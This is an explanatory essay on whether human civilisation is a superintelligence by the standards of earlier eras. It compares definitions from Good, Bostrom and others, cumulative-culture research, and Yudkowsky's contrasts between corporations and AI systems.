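# Whether human civilisation is a superintelligence by the standards of earlier eras, and what the word should mean

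## The question and the definitions it starts from

The word "superintelligence" refers to a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Most people who use it have future machines in mind. But the definition does not specify when the humans lived, which matters because human societies have changed so much. Present-day humanity, taken as one system, might qualify if compared with humans who lived in 1300, or in the Pleistocene, the geological epoch from about 2.6 million to 11,700 years ago.

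A physician trained at Bologna around 1300 was one of the better educated people in Europe. If he could watch the present for a year, he would see surgeons replace a heart valve and people talk across an ocean without noticeable delay. He would recognise some of what he saw as a better version of work done in his own world, such as the calculation of eclipses, which astronomers of his day already did from tables, though less exactly. He would have no category for much of the rest. He could reasonably conclude that whatever produced these things was far more capable than the whole of Christendom. But if he talked to people in the street, he would find that hardly any of them could explain how a telephone works and that few reasoned better than his colleagues in the medical faculty. He might also see no great advance in some domains, such as preaching or governing a city, and the definition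 requires one in nearly all domains.

A forager of 20,000 years ago would face a wider gap than the physician, because she would have no writing or astronomical tables to give her even a partial basis for comparison. But she too might find individual modern people unimpressive, since most could not track an animal or make a stone blade.

### What Good and Bostrom defined

Modern definitions of superintelligence descend from the "ultraintelligent machine", which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time, which may be a lower bar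 than his argument needs. Firms and laboratories with thousands of staff design computers, so a machine cleverer than any single designer could still be a worse designer than the industry as a whole.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in almost every field that matters. A chapter later he writes of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The second definition compares the intellect with the best human minds rather than with humans in general, and it adds the word "current". The chess program Deep Fritz meets neither definition because it is good only at chess. Bostrom leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it has conscious experience. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*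 (1998), also left both open, allowing for networked computers and even cultured brain tissue, but it ruled out companies and the scientific community.

The 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. Running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

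A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", a wording that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* adopts unchanged for its reference entry. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up at least once in every ten billion people, some 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. (A planet that could feed so many people would collapse under its own weight unless it were hollow or very light, as Bostrom admits, but the example needs only the head count.)

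A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however many of them work on it and however long they take. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and says it would be at least as large. Chimpanzees do not acquire complex language even under intensive human instruction, and more chimpanzees with more time would presumably do no better.

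Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, illustrates the division in her notes, *Superintelligence 5*, with a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Grace suspects that the collective form is more a means of getting faster or better results than a third way of being intelligent. She also points out that adding people is not equivalent to speeding one person up. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together would be only slightly faster than one.

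Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. He includes present-day humanity in that class if it eventually creates some form of superintelligence. This is a weak sense of "superintelligence", since it credits people with whatever their successors or machines may one day do. The dispute about civilisation concerns what a system can do directly, with the abilities it already has.

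### A threshold tied to the present

Bostrom makes the comparison with earlier humans when he discusses collective superintelligence. He sets the threshold high enough that today's humanity would not reach it through a 50 per cent rise in world population, or through a teaching method that let pupils finish a six-hour school day in four hours. He then ties the threshold to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. A system with fixed abilities could therefore count as a collective superintelligence if it appeared now but be unremarkable if it appeared in 2300. This is why Grace objected to a moving threshold.

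Bostrom observes that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene. He writes that, on the basis of this growth alone, current human collective intelligence could be regarded as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". He does not say here that it has reached superintelligence.

Bostrom treats communication separately. He suggests that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may have raised humanity's capacity to solve problems so much that another innovation of comparable effect would now produce a collective superintelligence. He adds in a note that the internet did not yet seem to have done as much. If he is right about writing, the same reasoning implies that literate humanity was already a collective superintelligence by the standard of humanity before writing. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, which goes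 further than the sentence about the Pleistocene.

The threshold is vague. A 50% rise in population falls well short, a thousandfold rise comes close, and the millionfold rise on MegaEarth is enough. "A Pleistocene baseline" is also vague, because the epoch lasted more than two million years, during which the brains of human ancestors grew a great deal. People in its last few thousand years had brains much like ours, but a comparison with our ancestors from early in the epoch would measure a change in brains as well as in numbers and organisation.

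Bostrom expects some readers to object that modern society does not look very intelligent, given the damage it does to its surroundings and the injustices it tolerates. He answers that intelligence in his sense does not include wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation of efficiently coordinated workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but destroys itself because it neglects precautions against a catastrophe. With enough problem-solving ability, it would still be a collective superintelligence. Even if the physician from Bologna found modern people foolish about what matters most, that would not show that their civilisation fails to meet this definition.

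### One brain, a society, and what money and tools can do

The physician sees results, which can come from at least three sources. One is the ability of a single brain. Another is collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group taken as one system, including its division of labour, tools and stored knowledge. A third is the power that equipment and wealth give to people who may understand very little about either. An infected wound illustrates the differences between them.

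In 1300 a man with a festering cut on his leg might have the wound washed with wine, then burned with a hot iron. If the infection reached his blood, he would probably die. Today a doctor prescribes antibiotics, and the man usually recovers.

The doctor's brain probably accounts for little of this difference. Seven hundred years is fewer than thirty generations, and a child born in Bologna in 1300 but brought up today could presumably go to medical school. Measured IQ rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, but Bostrom notes that researchers don't know how much of the rise reflects intelligence and how much reflects practice at the kind of puzzle used in the tests.

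The doctor does know much more than her predecessor. She knows that bacteria cause the infection and which drugs kill which bacteria, because other people found this out over several generations and passed it on. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up this way until no individual could have invented them alone. Bostrom suggests that even a small, isolated band might belong to a larger collective intelligence than it seems to, one that includes all the generations before it.

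A group's ability can also be at work when only one member is visibly acting. In Grace's example, somebody steals chewing gum from a shop run by the American retailer Target, and an employee can step in as quickly as any person would. The company contributed to that response by putting the employee there with a procedure to follow, which took months or years of thinking. An observer who timed only the response would credit it entirely to the employee.

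In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved, but the supply ran out and he died in March. The doctors had the knowledge but could not make enough of the drug. Today it is more common to have the drug without the knowledge. A patient who has never heard of bacteria can take the tablets and get well.

Suppose the modern doctor travelled to Bologna in 1300 without any equipment. She could save some lives by boiling the instruments and insisting that everyone wash, but she could not supply a course of antibiotics, because that takes a factory, purified chemicals and many people with skills she lacks. She would have the same brain and a small part of her society's knowledge, but nearly all of her power came from the society she had left.

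Superintelligence is a matter of cognitive performance, so wealth and machinery should not count towards it in themselves, but their effects are hard to separate out. Bostrom's "human baseline" for charting the progress of machines is a representative adult of around 2014 who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Even without counting organisations, this adult differs enormously from an adult of 1300, but may differ little once those sources and aids are removed.

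### Four yardsticks

Anyone who calls a system superintelligent has to say what it outperforms. This may be the best individual, the best organisation, all of present humanity, or humanity at an earlier date.

Good's standard of comparison was the best individual. Bostrom's was the best human brains in his 1998 definition and the best current human minds in the second of his 2014 definitions. A system meets this standard if it outperforms every individual person, even if a well-run team could still outperform it.

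*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the bar to the level of organisations, requiring an artificial superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, which is more than any existing firm or university can do. Using collectives as the standard avoids the unclear question of whether a superintelligence that might consist of millions of copies working in parallel is one individual or a crowd. The paper measures artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the median human on most cognitive tasks, so its definition of superintelligence also changes the comparison from one person to a group of experts.

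Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". Bostrom's account of how machines might develop uses a similar marker, the "civilization baseline", which is the combined intellectual capability of all present humanity. He reserves "strong superintelligence" for systems vastly above it. Present humanity cannot qualify by this standard, because it would have to surpass itself.

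The Pleistocene passage compares today's humanity with humanity at an earlier date. The answer can change with the date chosen, because humanity today is much further ahead of the foragers of 20,000 years ago than of Europeans in 1900. It also depends on whether the earlier humanity counts as one system or as a set of individuals, which again raises the distinction between one brain and a society.

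How much past experience can tell us about the danger from AI depends on how we define superintelligence. If a superintelligence only has to surpass the best individual human, firms and states may have qualified long ago, and the way people have fared among them is evidence about life with a superintelligence. If it has to surpass all of present humanity, nobody has yet lived alongside one, and the record of firms and states bears on the danger only by analogy.

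## The view that civilisation is already a superintelligence

Some writers think that human society is already a superintelligence. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, a lecture outline, the economist Brad DeLong writes, "We don't need to build superintelligence because we did it already."

This view rests on a definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems, whether the solver is a brain, a machine or an office full of people. DeWitt, in *The other superintelligence*, cannot think of a reasonable definition of an intelligent agent that would exclude human collectives, since they too form goals, make decisions and act on the world.

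The second step is that societies solve problems that none of their members could. DeWitt was writing from a conference where more than 6,500 people presented work on monitoring the climate from space. None of them alone could have designed a satellite, launched it and interpreted its readings.

The third step is the claim that most of this ability lies in shared systems rather than in individuals. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its effect on the wider economy, and concludes that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". If the scribe died, another could take his place, because most of the ability lay in the script, the accounting rules and the office that applied them.

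So, finally, the thing that outperforms humans is the society. DeWitt states this without qualification: "Human collectives are superintelligent."

The argument shows that a society can do more than any one of its members. But a single person is the easiest standard to exceed, and the argument leaves open whether societies outperform individuals by a wide margin in nearly all domains. It also needs to explain how a society comes to know things that nobody in it could have worked out.

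### How a collective brain works

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) give the best developed account in *Innovation in the collective brain*. They compare people in a society to neurons in a brain, and think inventions depend about as little on a lone genius as thoughts do on one particular neuron.

The process begins with social learning. People copy skills from others, preferring whoever seems most successful or has the most prestige. They can copy a technique without understanding why it works. Culture accumulates in this way, but people who depend on it are helpless without what they have copied. Muthukrishna and Henrich point to the many explorers who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked the local know-how.

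Population size matters because copying is imperfect. Most pupils end up worse than their teacher, so a skill lasts only if somebody in each generation matches or beats the teacher and becomes the next person to copy. In a model that Henrich published in 2004, the pupils' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Let z be the teacher's skill, α the amount by which the average pupil falls short, and β the spread of the results. The expected skill of the best of N pupils is then

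z − α + β ln N.

The skill improves from one generation to the next if β ln N is larger than α, and decays if it is smaller. If α is five times β, for example, it takes about 150 learners to maintain the skill, and a group of 50 will gradually lose it. Each doubling of the population raises the expected result by the same amount, about 0.7β.

Teaching, writing and printing make copying more accurate, which lowers α. A society that tolerates deviation has a higher β. Most deviations are mistakes, but learners can pick out the few that are improvements.

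Interconnection matters because N includes only the people whose skills a learner can observe. A million people in villages that have no contact with each other count as many small populations. Muthukrishna and Henrich give marriage customs as an example of what can connect such groups, since marrying outside the clan can join separate clans into a tribe.

The last part of the mechanism is recombination, in which people combine existing ideas into new ones. This would explain why several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelled among islands. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made them a commercial success. Luck also plays a part, but it usually helps people who already know the problem. Charles Goodyear discovered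 vulcanised rubber when some rubber touched a hot stove, and he knew what he had found because he had learned about the industry's difficulties from a rubber company.

Recombination could make knowledge grow much faster than Henrich's formula implies. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models contact between populations and finds that the number of cultural traits grows polynomially with population size, so a small increase in people can produce a disproportionate increase in traits.

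Muthukrishna concludes, in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". But connection alone may not be enough. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of reasoning and suppressing others.

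### Tasmania, Oceania and the laboratory

Henrich built his model to explain an apparent loss of knowledge in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and bone tools later disappeared from its archaeological record. Henrich argues that the isolated population was too small to keep producing pupils as good as their teachers. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists two rival explanations, chance and a sensible decision to stop making tools that were no longer worth the effort. It also notes that some small populations have maintained highly complex technologies, and that population size has less effect in the model under more realistic assumptions.

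Others doubt that Tasmanian technology declined at all. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) rejects Henrich's explanation for Tasmania and similar explanations of earlier changes in the Stone Age. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record which points out that the bone tools Tasmanians lost were simpler than the stone tools, clothes and canoes they went on making. This fits poorly with Henrich's model, which implies that the skills hardest to copy should disappear first.

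*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the tools and their working parts. Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column that a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one unit and a crab trap with a baited lever counts as sixteen. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had several times as many kinds as the smallest groups. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that contact between islands also went with richer toolkits.

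Ten groups is a small sample, and two earlier systematic tests had found no effect. Kline and Boyd replied that those tests used continental populations whose contact with their neighbours nobody had measured. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes the Oceanian result, finding that neither the fishing data nor the Tasmanian data support the model.

The main rival theory is that people build more elaborate tools where failing to get food is more dangerous. On this view, a tool has many parts because the extra parts make it more efficient. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour this theory, and that Henrich's model works only if skill levels are implausibly high.

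Larger farming populations do seem to have more elaborate toolkits. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 small-scale food-producing groups and found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in their total number of parts, with both population and tools on a logarithmic scale. The risk of running out of food did not explain the pattern. But according to a survey that *Expanding the causal menu* quotes, more than two-thirds of all tests have failed to support the population hypothesis.

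Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, reran such models with a definition from the American social scientist Herbert Simon and found that population size mattered much less. They add that the available evidence cannot show which definition is right.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) assigned people to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The larger groups were better at keeping both techniques and improved on them more often. *Complexity and technological evolution* accepts the experiment as evidence that larger groups are better at maintaining a complex technology, but not as evidence about how technology becomes more complex.

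Muthukrishna and colleagues let each new participant learn from one or five people in the previous round. Over ten rounds, participants who learned from five people became steadily better at an image-editing task, while those who learned from one did not improve. A second experiment began with trained experts in tying knots. Skill declined in later rounds, faster and further among people who learned from only one person.

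*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Participants saw planes by one, two or four predecessors, and flight distances improved over the rounds only for those who saw one. That improvement was no greater than among people who practised alone. Seeing several planes may have overloaded participants' working memory, so they copied less selectively. The task may matter too, since anyone can improve a paper plane by throwing it and adjusting the folds, but few people could work out a complicated knot by themselves.

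The evidence that population size by itself makes a society more capable is weak for foragers and somewhat better for farmers. This weakens Bostrom's remark about a Pleistocene baseline, which relied on population growth alone. It weakens the general argument that society is superintelligent less, because that argument depends on cumulative culture but not on any particular explanation of it.

### Markets and bureaucracies as the inhuman part

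In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the industrial revolution already showed all the usual signs of the "singularity", the moment when technology is supposed to transform life beyond prediction. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed profoundly, and vast systems for processing information appeared in the form of markets and modern bureaucracies. Shalizi thinks this singularity was over by the end of 1918.

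He describes a singularity without a superintelligence. These systems never stop calculating, but he says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and he avoids the word "purpose" because it makes them sound too human. In his view, even the people who run markets and bureaucracies are expendable to them.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without hearing about it. Election results and government statistics are similar summaries. All of these summaries leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Before 2008 central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis was building. The paper describes large AI models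 as another technology of this kind, which summarises and rearranges what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on the letters of millions of earlier writers.

They infer that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from more pressing questions, such as who gains from these systems and who loses. They expect AI to need work like the fights for libel laws, peer review and deposit insurance, which helped make earlier technologies tolerable. They allowed that artificial agents are possible in principle, but considered existing systems very far from that and thought larger models would not close the gap. This part of their case depends most on when they wrote it. A year later Evans, with different co-authors, was describing AI agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks to the copies and combine the results.

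Farrell and Shalizi have since restated their position in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still deny that institutions or existing AI have anything like intentions, but they now give more attention to power. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought and stored the crop, could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it all at the higher grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how. People can therefore lose out under a system that has no intentions, because others exploit the details it leaves out.

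### Weyl, DeLong and Evans on what follows for AI

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, claimed in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because each has capabilities that humans lack on their own (reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). This is a low bar, since a rowing crew also has capabilities that no single rower has, and nobody would call it a superintelligence.

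Weyl also wants to judge intelligence partly by whether a system monitors itself and adjusts to new information, not just by how many problems it can solve. One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese approach to manufacturing that gave factory workers selected information about the whole production process so they could improve their own part of it. He infers that AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about systems designed to run without people.

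DeLong uses the term "anthology intelligence" for a collective, cumulative and self-reinforcing intelligence made up of many individual brains. Following Henrich, he thinks humans are not much cleverer than other apes but learn from each other for much longer. He asks whether our collective intelligence is "superwise" or only "more powerfully superstupid", which recalls Bostrom's point that intelligence does not include wisdom.

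Later in 2025, DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* described markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems that make large societies possible but can terrify the people caught in them. DeLong tentatively suggests that new AI systems differ because they are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. That difference makes the comparison less reassuring, because people had generations to develop courts and regulators in response to bureaucracy and may not have as long with AI.

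Evans and colleagues focus more on the future than the others do. They expect the next "intelligence explosion" to be social, with billions of humans working alongside even more AI agents, and they call the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". In their view, each earlier explosion, such as the arrival of language or writing, let larger groups of people think together without changing their individual brains. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, likewise attribute self-improvement to civilisation as a whole.

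Part of their evidence comes from a study by Evans and other researchers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning resembled a debate between speakers with different views who questioned and corrected each other. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to argue with themselves, and the behaviour increased when training rewarded only correct answers.

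If this is right, good reasoning may need several perspectives, but they need not be human, since the whole debate took place inside one model. A society of AI agents could also outperform humanity with no human members, and the people affected would have little reason to care that it was a society. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, but they also call for courts, audits and other institutions in which AI systems check each other, which would be unnecessary if social intelligence were safe by nature.

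DeWitt is the least reassured of those who accept the word "superintelligence". He thinks people have already given up much of their control to superior minds, and that inventing an artificial one would still be a pivotal moment in history.

### Whether a society is a single thinker

One objection to this view is that only the members of a society think, and "society" is just a name for them. Farrell and colleagues observe that people find large systems easier to understand as characters in a story, which may be why they talk about what "the market" wants.

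In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that has goals and reasonably consistent beliefs about the world, and that acts on those beliefs to pursue those goals. A group can meet these conditions without a brain or conscious experience, but keeping its beliefs consistent is harder than it looks.

Suppose a town council has three members. They agree that the town should build a dam if floods are getting worse and a dam would hold, and otherwise should not. They vote as follows.

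| | Are floods getting worse? | Would a dam hold? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building the dam and then refuses to build it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers while treating all members alike, treating all questions alike, and accepting every consistent set of opinions.

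A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. The council could vote only on the first two questions and let the answer to the third follow from them. It would then build a dam that two of its three members oppose. The council would have a view of its own, and a procedure that keeps its views consistent over time. This is roughly what List and Pettit think a group needs to be an agent.

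A court, a company or a well-organised state can pass this test, but a market cannot, because it produces prices without acting towards any goal. Humanity as a whole also fails, because it has no procedure for resolving contradictions, and its governments act on opposite answers to the same question and spend heavily to defeat each other's plans.

The objection therefore succeeds against DeWitt if he means that all of humanity is one agent, but not if he means that particular countries are agents. It does not refute DeLong. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence only by how well a system performs, so humanity could in principle qualify without being an agent.

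One common fear about AI is of a very capable system that pursues its own goals. Companies and states have goals, but each is far less capable than humanity as a whole, which has no common goal. Anyone who uses human history to predict how such an AI would behave therefore has to rely on a precedent that lacks either the capability or the goals.

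## The view that no human group qualifies

Bostrom gave two reasons in 1998 why companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single human brain, even though they can do some things that no individual can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Bostrom's use of "intellect" is unclear. He allows a superintelligence to consist of networked computers, so having separate parts does not disqualify a system, but he does not explain what else would disqualify a company. The point about conversation is clearer. A company can employ a spokesman, but anyone who talks to him is dealing with one brain and whatever his colleagues told him beforehand.

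The 1998 definition required superiority in "practically every field", and Bostrom listed general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Under his 2014 account of collective superintelligence, the system may consist of many intellects, has to excel only across many very general domains, and no longer needs wisdom. Today's companies still don't qualify, because they would have to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including themselves. That obstacle disappears if the comparison is with the Pleistocene. The objection about conversation remains, since Pleistocene foragers could converse too.

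Luke Muehlhauser has a similar objection about breadth. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than people and actively try to become more so. Muehlhauser answered this sort of argument by saying that an organisation is rarely the best at music, proving theorems and writing novels all at once. His objection is weaker against humanity as a whole than against any particular firm, because humanity includes the best composer, mathematician and novelist. But including the best novelist only makes humanity as good at writing novels as that novelist.

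### Yudkowsky's list

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, goes through the properties that could make an AI system dangerous and considers which of them corporations have. Corporations have several because their employees do. They can reason about almost any subject, take the wider world into account when planning, and predict and deceive people. The dispute is about how far their abilities exceed those of their employees.

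They exceed them most on tasks that many people can work on at the same time. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On tasks that do not divide in this way, Yudkowsky puts corporations somewhere between below average and the level of a very good individual. If a firm the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but it would probably not have played much better than he did or beaten the world champion. (Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against a team drawn from the whole world.)

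Six years later AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players alive. It is hard to divide the task of choosing a move among many people, but much easier to divide the work of writing a program that chooses moves. If a company's tools count as part of its intelligence, the company can sometimes get around the limit Yudkowsky describes.

Serial speed is how fast a system can carry out steps that have to follow one another. If a tenth of a job consists of such steps, even an unlimited number of workers can finish it at most ten times faster than one worker. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over their staff. For example, according to the introductory site AISafety.info, no number of people could together write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move.

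Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. Such an agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but the observer should not expect its guess to be 10 per cent too high, because the agent could use any grounds for that expectation to correct the guess. The nearest human example is the stock market, where anyone who claims to predict 10 per cent monthly changes in the share prices of large companies is probably mistaken. A company's own estimates are not efficient in this sense, though the market's estimate of the company may be. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception, in limited domains, for the very few corporations with well-funded internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events.

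An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot expect to find a better way to achieve the agent's goals than the one the agent chooses. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient at chess relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that he has missed something.

Nobody reasons this way about a company. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that investors had known about for years. Such mistakes persist because investors cannot make money by correcting them. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer with a well-designed contract could reliably get the best nuclear power station that humans can imagine.

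The list also includes unpredictability. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a system cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. One cause is that the system is more intelligent than the observer. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "Vingean unpredictability", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Corporations do not generally have it, because the people who make their plans think much like the people trying to guess those plans.

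The last property is the ability to improve one's own basic algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns and reasons. An AI system might be able to rewrite these, but a corporation can't, because almost all of its thinking happens in human brains. Yudkowsky adds that few corporations try even the cruder improvements open to them. They may avoid prediction markets because the results embarrass overconfident managers, and attempts to redesign how everyone works tend to end in bureaucracy.

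This is one reason he expects that an AI system could gain much more than a firm from investing in its own intelligence. The AI system might also enlarge a single mind or add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a firm can only hire more people, who then have to explain things to each other.

Yudkowsky therefore objects to two conclusions that people draw from calling corporations superintelligences. One is that AI would be no more dangerous than a corporation, which ignores the properties AI would have and corporations lack. The other is that corporations are the real danger, which changes the subject unless the speaker has already shown that a machine superintelligence would be harmless or is very unlikely. The Harvard Gazette quotes Weyl as saying that superintelligence is "already all around us". Someone who agrees with him would still have to show that the existing kind resembles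 the kind people fear.

### How a later age cools its houses

Human history provides a better example of unpredictability than corporations do. In *Strong uncontainability*, Yudkowsky imagines asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. She would understand the problem and might sensibly suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but she would not suggest air conditioning.

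An air conditioner uses an electric motor to compress a gas, which makes the gas hot. The gas gives off this heat outdoors and becomes cold when it expands indoors. Even if the woman had an exact drawing of the machine, she would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because she would not know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do.

Yudkowsky calls a system strongly uncontainable when it can use strategies that depend on facts the observer does not know. The observer could examine the winning plan and see no merit in it. He says the twentieth century has this property relative to the tenth, and adds that a tenth-century observer arguably could not check the best modern solutions to most practical problems.

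The example increases concern about AI. People in the tenth century could not anticipate the twentieth, although people in both centuries had human brains, and Yudkowsky asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of nature. He thinks human psychology is an especially likely source of surprises, because it is complicated and poorly understood and has produced surprises before.

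He also gives reasons for doubt. Where people know a domain very well, they can set limits on what any intelligence could do there. No intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, or beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. The apparent absence of visitors from other stars is weak evidence against some exotic possibilities, such as faster-than-light travel.

The woman from the tenth century could also learn. With a patient teacher, she might understand the air conditioner within weeks, whereas a chimpanzee never would. Yudkowsky leaves open whether we would resemble the woman or the chimpanzee when faced with a superintelligence's methods. If we resembled the woman, we could at least check an AI system's plan once someone explained the missing facts.

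### Today's civilisation seen from the tenth century

Yudkowsky applied his list to corporations and compared them with people of their own time. A tenth-century observer who applied it to the whole of today's civilisation would get different results.

Civilisation seems to pass the test of uncontainability, but the test is fairly easy, since one unfamiliar fact can be enough to pass it. By the tenth century some people in China knew that a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal burns violently, and nobody in England did. An English soldier who saw the recipe would not have recognised it as a weapon. The Chinese were strongly uncontainable relative to him in this respect, but that is no reason to call tenth-century China a superintelligence. Modern civilisation is a more impressive case because the unfamiliar facts span medicine, farming, transport, war and much else, though they matter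 less to running a village meeting or consoling a widow.

Civilisation falls short only partly on serial speed, because computers have made some of its work much faster, even though human brains presumably work no faster than they did a thousand years ago. A tenth-century astronomer needed long calculations to predict an eclipse, while a laptop can do the same calculation in less than a second because it performs billions of steps a second, many of them one after another. A phone can play better chess at one second a move than any human can, although AISafety.info is right that no crowd of unaided people could do the same. News from a distant frontier, which might have taken weeks to reach a tenth-century court, now arrives almost at once.

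Human groups do fail in this way when the steps of a task have to pass through human minds one after another. People still need years to master a difficult science or bring up a child, and governments may need as long to negotiate a treaty. A tenth-century king could sometimes decide faster than a modern cabinet.

Civilisation's speed therefore depends on whether we count its machines as part of it. If we do, AI systems presumably count too, and civilisation might eventually pass the speed test in nearly every domain. But that speed would then come from the AI systems whose dangers the comparison was supposed to help us judge.

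Efficiency also varies by domain. A tenth-century physician could not expect to improve on the modern treatment of an infected wound. But he could guess, without any modern knowledge, that rulers who start wars will often underestimate how long the wars will last, or that a great building will cost more than estimated. If he can predict the direction of these errors, today's civilisation is not epistemically efficient even relative to him.

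Instrumental efficiency is harder to assess because it depends on an agent's own goals, and humanity as a whole has none. The test can be applied to a single government. Once someone had explained the situation to him, an experienced adviser from the tenth century would probably sometimes think of a better plan than the government's.

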